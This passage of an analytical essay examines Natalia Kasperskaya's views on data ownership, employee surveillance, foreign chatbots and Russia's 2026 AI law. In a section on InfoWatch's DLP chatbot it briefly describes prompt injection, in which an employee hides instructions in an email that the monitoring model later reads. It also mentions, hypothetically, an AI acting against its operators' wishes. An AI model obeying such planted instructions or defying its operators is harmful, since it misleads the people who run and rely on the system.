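Kasperskaya's distrust of devices predates her warning about deepfakes. In a 2018 lecture at ITMO University in St Petersburg, reported in ITMO News' *New Technologies Pose New Threats*, she asked why a simple flashlight app should need access to a user's contacts, photographs and microphone. She said someone could switch on the camera remotely without the owner noticing, and that televisions with voice and gesture control can hear and see everything in the room. She also said a smartphone really belongs to its manufacturer, and gave the example of a colleague who removed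 the manufacturer's restrictions from his phone, which the company blocked within days.

The advice about permissions is sound, and users can act on it by refusing them. She also argued that technological sovereignty, a country's ability to set its own technological agenda, helps keep foreign intelligence agencies away from personal information. She thought only the United States had such sovereignty. A much weaker part of the lecture was her claim that features of Bitcoin's code indicated that a group of American cryptographers had created it. Those features do not prove this.

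By February 2021 she was describing an attack that used AI. She said in RT's *There's no anonymity anymore* (2021) that a phone's accelerometer, the sensor that counts steps, also registers the tiny movements of typing. According to her, every app can read the sensor and a neural network can turn the movements into text, so encrypted messengers such as Telegram offer no real protection. She is right that encryption protects a message on its way between phones but not on a phone that someone is already spying on. Researchers have also shown that motion sensors can reveal some of what people type. But recovering a PIN in a laboratory is much easier than reading any message on any phone, and since 2018 Android has largely cut off accelerometer readings to apps running in the background. She made a possible attack sound routine, as she would again in Sochi that September. She advised people to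 assume that anything they put into a device will leak.

### Who should own personal data

Her most controversial statement on privacy comes from an interview with the state news agency TASS. "I believe that data should be owned by the state," she said, as translated in *Russian Internet Data Should Belong to the State, Says Top Tech CEO* (The Moscow Times, 30 November 2016). The data included search queries, photographs and locations. She argued that it no longer belonged to users because they had already sent it into the digital sphere, and that state ownership would keep it from foreign companies, which could easily use it to work out Russians' political preferences.

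The first reason doesn't support the conclusion. A patient who emails an X-ray to a doctor has shared it with the doctor, not given it up to everyone. Even if users lost their claim to whatever they put online, it wouldn't follow that the state had acquired one.

The second reason is more serious, since foreign companies do collect such data and a foreign government may be able to demand it. But a state that owned the data could infer the same political preferences, and it can arrest people for them. NeMoskva's *Is it possible to get rid of electronic surveillance?* (2024) describes how the Russian authorities use digital technology to control citizens, especially opponents of the war. For a Russian who opposes the war, the state is almost certainly a more dangerous holder of a search history than Google, though Google may well be more dangerous for a Russian army officer.

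Her proposal was extreme even by the standards of Russian officials at the time. Earlier in 2016, Alexander Zharov, then head of Roskomnadzor, had suggested a "national big data operator" to control how companies used people's data, according to East-West Digital News' *Russia considers creating a "national Big Data operator"*. Igor Shchegolev, an aide to Putin, insisted at the same forum that the whole process needed the user's consent. Kasperskaya's reported argument does not involve consent. That September she had also told a business conference that the government's plan to decrypt and analyse all Russians' internet traffic was a good thing, according to The Interpreter's *IT Developer Kasparskaya Supports Government Decryption of Russian Internet* (2016). Navalny's foundation responded that she had a business interest in selling traffic-inspection software to the state.

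Kasperskaya came closest to replying in the RT interview, where she said the loss of anonymity shouldn't be much of a problem for an ordinary, law-abiding citizen, while "some James Bond" would need a push-button phone and a mask. This reasoning holds only if the law stays the same. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, and Kribrum's archive of posts goes back years before that.

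She sounded quite different in remarks to the newspaper Izvestia, which PLUSworld's *Natalia Kasperskaya stands for 'digital code'* summarises without a date. She complained that companies mostly collect data in a legal grey zone, and listed privacy violations by government authorities among the resulting abuses, alongside fraud and blackmail. She wanted laws on digital identity, the privacy of identity and the circulation of user data, and warned of "digital 'Fukushimas'" if the collection went on unchecked. The two positions fit together only if she trusts the state as an institution but distrusts some of its officials. Since the Izvestia remarks are undated, it is also possible that she changed her mind.

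### Watching employees

InfoWatch's DLP and Prediction software subjects employees to much of the surveillance that Kasperskaya warned smartphone users about. Readers could easily conclude that she objects to surveillance only when someone other than her customers is doing it.

A flashlight app doesn't need a microphone, though, while a system for stopping leaks can't work without reading outgoing messages. The employer also owns the computers and can tell staff about the monitoring in advance. This defence works for software that catches a spreadsheet of passport numbers on its way to a private mailbox, but it is weaker for software that analyses how employees behave. Almost anything they do might be relevant to that analysis, which is a reason to collect all of it. Employees also can't remove the monitoring program without leaving their job, whereas users can delete a flashlight app.

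Her warnings also partly serve her business interests. InfoWatch stands to gain from the tougher penalties for data leaks that she called for, because companies will pay more to prevent leaks when they have more to fear from them. But she has been just as firm in advising people to keep their faces out of databases and their secrets off their phones, which doesn't help InfoWatch sell anything.

Her own principle about single centres raises a harder problem for the product, because a DLP system keeps everything it collects in one database. An intruder who got in would find the client's confidential documents and a record of who had handled them. InfoWatch can encrypt the database and restrict access to it, but the operator of the state biometric system can do the same with its database of faces.

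## Foreign chatbots, exaggerated claims and the rules for AI

Russian critics of ChatGPT and other large language models make three complaints that are easy to confuse: foreign models carry foreign values, requests sent to them leak data, and people overestimate what they can do. Kasperskaya has emphasized the third most. Her available dated remarks run from August 2025 to November 2026. Over that period, she went from predicting the technology's decline to wondering whether it would put an end to her own industry.

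### From "greatly overrated" to a worrying sign

Kasperskaya told her audience in Novosibirsk that language models were overrated and would soon decline. According to Novosibirsk State University, she recommended working instead on control systems for driverless vehicles and on processing medical test data. In such fields, AI would do routine work and offer recommendations, while people would make the decisions.

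Doubting chatbots was reasonable, because a language model builds its reply piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far, and a false statement can be as likely as a true one. Someone who asks about an obscure court case may get an invented case number, date and quotation, all in the right format. Engineers call this hallucination. Kasperskaya listed it, along with fraud and data leaks, among the risks of AI and biometrics in Kommersant's *Уязвимая защита* (2026), published in June for a series on the future of banking. Models still hallucinate, so that part of her complaint is still valid.

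Her prediction of decline was wrong. As of late 2026, the strongest models can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They run the program, read the error messages and try again.

In November 2026, Kasperskaya described two people who had used AI to build close imitations of Microsoft Office and Adobe's software in a day, according to Lenta.ru's *В России предупредили о серьезных рисках для экономики из-за ИИ* (2026), which cites TASS. The copies lacked some functions, but she called such cases a worrying sign and asked, "What if we then have to shut down the whole software field?" She thought many people could lose their jobs in the medium term.

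Lenta.ru doesn't name the two people, so it is hard to check how good the copies were. An office program also has to open twenty years of other people's files correctly, and someone has to fix it when it fails. Still, Kasperskaya's choice of example is revealing, because she represents the companies that sell replacements for foreign programs. If two people really can copy Microsoft Office in a day, Russia could replace foreign programs for almost nothing, which would be very good for import substitution but very bad for those companies.

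She kept one part of her earlier scepticism, saying it was too early to speak of such job losses because AI companies had not shown a viable business model and perhaps never would. Lenta.ru cites the late-October fall in the shares of Intel, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in support. But a falling share price reflects what investors expect to earn, not whether a model can write a spreadsheet program. Even if several AI companies went bankrupt, anyone who had already downloaded a model could go on using it.

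### Do models carry their makers' values?

No dated statement by Kasperskaya that foreign models carry foreign values is available, but Putin has often made this claim. Kohanets reports in *Russia Bets on “Sovereign AI” to Guard Culture From Western Digital Influence* that Putin told the Russian Geographical Society in a speech that copying Western technology would lead to "technological and ideological dependence", and that Russia's models must be based on its own culture and traditional values.

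A developer can influence the opinions a model expresses at two stages. The first is the choice of training text. A model trained on a thousand English-language articles about the war in Ukraine for every Russian-language one will tend to repeat the English-language account. The second is tuning, in which people follow the company's instructions to write example answers or mark which of two replies is better. Tuning can teach a model to avoid a subject, present both sides or take a side.

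Chayka and Sukhov (2023), in *Comparing Chatbots Trained In Different Languages*, tried to measure the result by asking ChatGPT-3 and RuGPT-3, a model from the Russian bank Sber, ten questions on which Washington and Moscow disagree. The questions included who shot down the Malaysian airliner over Donbas in 2014, who blew up the Nord Stream pipeline and whether NATO is involved in the war in Ukraine. They asked each model every question in Russian and in English. An answer scored one point if it matched the position of the model's home government, zero if it was neutral and minus one if it opposed that position, so totals could run from minus ten to ten.

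ChatGPT scored 8 in both Russian and English, and RuGPT scored minus 2 in Russian and minus 3 in English. ChatGPT's answers matched the US government's position on nine questions out of ten, while RuGPT's contradicted the Kremlin's on five.

This is weak evidence, because Chayka and Sukhov asked only ten questions, tested models that are now long out of date, and don't explain who graded the answers. Their scoring also doesn't distinguish loyalty from accuracy. A Dutch court found in 2022 that a Russian-made missile fired from separatist-held territory had brought the airliner down, so a model that gives this answer may simply be right. The scores don't support their claim that answers are generally closer to the government's position in the national language either. ChatGPT's scores were identical in both languages, and RuGPT's differed on one question, about American support for Black Lives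 Matter.

The RuGPT result still suggests that a model built in Russia won't necessarily express official Russian views. Sber's developers evidently hadn't made theirs do so. Chayka and Sukhov expected this to change as Russian AI developed.

### The leak in the request box

In 2023, some Russian scholars were describing language models as a possible superweapon of psychological warfare. Bylevskiy, who teaches at Moscow State Linguistic University, argued that year in *Culturological reconstruction of ChatGPT's socio-cultural threats and information security of Russian citizens* that this danger is hypothetical and overestimated, and that talk of it hides the leaks already happening. He cites Samsung, whose employees had typed trade secrets into ChatGPT that spring.

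Bylevskiy believes that OpenAI chooses texts and grades answers in line with its own interests and American law, and that it could make ChatGPT more anti-Russian if relations got worse. His account of the technology is partly wrong. He describes a program that picks fragments from a library and joins them up, but a model stores patterns and mostly composes new sentences. His ranking of the risks doesn't depend on that mistake.

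Ordinary use of a chatbot can leak data. An employee who asks a chatbot to shorten a contract sends the contract to the provider's servers. Even if the connection is encrypted, the servers have to decrypt the text before the model can process it, and the provider may keep a copy. An intruder, a careless staff member or a foreign court may then be able to access it. The provider may also use the text to train later models.

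A Moscow court has already ruled on such a case, which the news agency Moskva describes in *В Госдуме считают лишним регулирование применения ИИ в корпоративных делах* (2026). An engineering company dismissed a senior manager for uploading documents from a protected internal system to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and the court refused to reinstate her. The company claimed only that the upload had created a risk of interception. The company also found that she had been copying work emails to her private address, which is an ordinary leak. Anton Tkachev, a deputy chair of the Duma's IT committee, concluded that the case was about corporate hygiene and that business use of AI needs no separate law.

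It is less clear how common such leaks are. CNews' *Скрытая угроза* (2026) reports that Kaspersky Lab found 97 percent of Russian companies have had problems with employees' uncontrolled use of AI. Kaspersky Lab sells protection against such problems, and "problems" can range from a stolen database to a badly written email.

The danger depends more on where the model runs than on who made it. A company can download some foreign models and run them on its own machines, so its requests stay inside the company, though the model keeps any foreign bias. A Russian chatbot on a Russian provider's servers avoids that bias and keeps the contract in the country, but the user still hands the contract to another company.

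InfoWatch makes money from this fear. In November 2026 CNews reported that the company had updated its products to reduce the risk of leaks when employees use generative AI. InfoWatch has also built a language model into its own DLP system. In *Место технологий GPT в ИБ-решениях*, the company's director of innovation, Arefyev, describes a chat window where a security officer can type ordinary questions about employees, such as who has been using private email, whom a certain Gorshkov talks to in the commercial department, or what a certain Shubin has been writing to someone at a competitor over the past 60 days. Of the seven models InfoWatch tried, only YandexGPT and GigaChat are Russian. The others include Google's Gemma, the French Mistral and DeepSeek.

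Trying foreign models doesn't mean putting them in a product, and InfoWatch could have run them on its own machines. Hallucination is a more serious problem. If the model summarizes two months of Shubin's letters wrongly, he may have to explain to his employer something he never wrote. Kasperskaya's rule that AI should recommend and people should decide would help if the officer reads the letters before acting on the summary.

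Арефьев also warns of prompt injection, in which someone words a request so that the model ignores its rules. InfoWatch filters the officer's questions, blocks dangerous database commands such as one that deletes a table, and checks the answers before showing them. An employee who suspects surveillance might instead hide instructions to the model in an email that the system will later collect. Filtering the officer's questions wouldn't catch that, though the later checks might limit the damage.

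### Chatbots in place of textbooks

Kasperskaya wants the law to limit AI in education because, she argues, education directly affects people's lives. In July 2026 she complained that the government's bill would let schools use AI instead of textbooks. She has a point about checking, because experts can read a textbook before any child does, while a chatbot gives each pupil a different text that no teacher has seen.

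Others worry more about what chatbots do to pupils' thinking. www1.ru's *Schoolchild asked AI* (2026) quotes Vladislav Lektorsky of the Russian Academy of Sciences as saying that pupils get ready-made answers from ChatGPT and may lose the habit of analysing things for themselves. Konstantin Vorontsov, who heads a machine learning laboratory at Moscow State University, says in RT's *Россиянам объяснили, почему детям бесполезно запрещать нейросети* (2026) that he would rather develop AI suited to children's ages than ban it.

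Both men know the field, but neither offers measurements to support his opinion. They may both be right, because a program that solves a pupil's equation would probably have very different effects from one that prompts the pupil for the next step. To find out, researchers could teach two groups the same material, give one a chatbot, and then test both without it.

The government has chosen something close to Vorontsov's approach. In September 2026 the education ministry allowed AI in schoolwork but varied access by age, according to Antipov's *Нейросети заходят в российские школы по новым правилам* (2026). Two months later the education minister, Sergei Kravtsov, warned that pupils don't understand the risks of foreign models. Most pupils use American ones, according to Moskva 24's report of his remarks. For a Russian teenager, an American chatbot may also be one of the few sources that will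 contradict the school's account of the war, which is a reason for the ministry to dislike such chatbots and for others to want to keep them.

### The law she wanted and the law she got

Until 2026 Russia mostly relied on voluntary rules for AI. *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model* (Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko, 2025) describes a voluntary code of conduct from 2021 that 335 businesses and 21 federal and regional agencies had adopted. Under the code, people always remain responsible for what AI does, and AI should never make managerial decisions or moral choices.

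In 2025 Senator Vladimir Kozhin set up a working group, which Kasperskaya joined, to draft a binding law against risky uses of generative AI. ComNews' *Глава АРПП раскритиковала законопроект Минцифры об ИИ* (2026) reports her saying on her Telegram channel that Putin saw the draft on 9 December 2025 and supported it. The Ministry of Digital Development then spent six months rewriting it. She wrote that the bill that reached the Duma in June 2026 was about supporting the use of AI and no longer about regulating it. "Why support its use is completely unclear," she added, since people can simply use it.

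Her group's draft did not restrict the development of AI, so that Russia would not fall behind. It did restrict the use of AI in education, public administration, lawmaking and other fields that directly affect people. It also introduced the term "trusted AI" for systems that had passed a security check. The checks would be carried out by the FSB, FSTEC (the agency that certifies security products), and a consortium of research institutes and more than ten companies that develop AI.

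She wrote that the ministry's bill contained no limits on use and replaced trusted AI with "sovereign" AI, which essentially meant AI created on Russian territory. She objected that this does not guarantee safety. This is a good argument, and a striking one from a leading advocate of domestic software. A model trained in Moscow can hallucinate or leak data as easily as one trained in California, and RuGPT's answers show that a Russian model's output may not even match the government's opinions. Her own alternative also has a weakness, because if companies in the consortium took part in the checks, some of them would be judging their competitors.

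She attacked the bill almost weekly that summer. In late June she said that its definition of AI would fit Microsoft Excel, according to Nakanune.RU. In early July she told the same site that the government had rushed the bill in without public hearings and in the interests of business. She thought it would mainly benefit Yandex and Sber. Artem Karpov, of the AI company ArchiTech AI, told ComNews that he wouldn't call it a law written for particular companies, but that rules built around large national models strengthen the firms that already have the data and computing power. Her association represents many firms without those resources, so her criticism was also in their interest.

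The radio station Business FM reported in June that the new version of the bill was much milder than the previous one and that the ministry had listened to many of business's fears. Some companies preferred the new version, though they admitted that parts of it were questionable. But on 11 July Kasperskaya complained to Business FM that going from introduction to adoption in a week was unprecedented for the IT industry, and that the law ignored the experts.

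Putin signed the law on 26 July. It provides a legal basis for large AI models and lets developers train them on copyrighted works to which they have lawful access, according to Moskva. It recognises two kinds of Russian model, "national" and "sovereign". Tkachev expects national models to be open to all citizens and sovereign ones to serve the security agencies and other closed parts of the economy. RBC's *Свобода или регулирование* (2026) reports that the first provisions took effect in September and so far don't restrict developers. Kasperskaya's group therefore got the freedom it had wanted for AI development, but not the limits on use that were the point of its draft.

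The differences Kasperskaya listed between the two bills do not include responsibility for AI's mistakes or the labelling of generated content, so they don't show what she wants on either. Under the voluntary code, people are responsible and should always know when they are dealing with AI. Lawyers are still looking for firmer rules, and at a conference in Kazan experts proposed compulsory insurance for the owners of AI systems, according to the legal information service Garant. Bylevskiy would make ChatGPT carry a warning that it is an automated American service whose answers need checking, and would let the state block it if it did not. Kasperskaya's list contains no ban on foreign models, but her security check would presumably have been hard for them to pass, since OpenAI is unlikely to open its systems to the FSB.

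Kasperskaya wants AI to recommend rather than decide, and she wants it kept out of lawmaking. Both rules would leave an official in charge, but they work less well when AI produces recommendations faster than anyone can check them, because the official may end up approving everything. People could also lose control more drastically, if an AI system acted against its operators' wishes and they couldn't stop it. Her remarks in Novosibirsk and in November 2026 are about overrated products, jobs and industries, and don't address that danger. The voluntary code at least touches on it by asking developers to report promptly any AI that has become a "strong" system.

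### Values by law

If the state requires AI models to reflect traditional values, it can extend its censorship to them. A reader who opens a blocked website sees an error message and knows that something is missing, but a tuned model can leave out the same facts in a friendly, fluent answer without the reader noticing. Since Russia punishes "false information" about its army, the safest way for a developer to comply with Russian law would be to have the model repeat the defence ministry's version of events.

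Defenders of sovereign AI would answer that someone always tunes the model. If Russia leaves this to OpenAI, a company under American law will decide what Russian schoolchildren read about Ukraine, and no Russian voter or court can change its decisions. That is true, and it is a good reason for Russia to build its own models, but not to take away the others. Someone who can put the same question to an American, a Chinese and a Russian chatbot can compare the answers and will notice when one is evasive.

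Kasperskaya proposes restricting where people may use AI and checking whether it is secure. She doesn't call for rules on values. But her proposals would give the FSB a say in which models count as trusted, and the FSB already has a broad idea of what threatens Russia's security. It could easily come to treat an unwelcome answer about the war as a security flaw.
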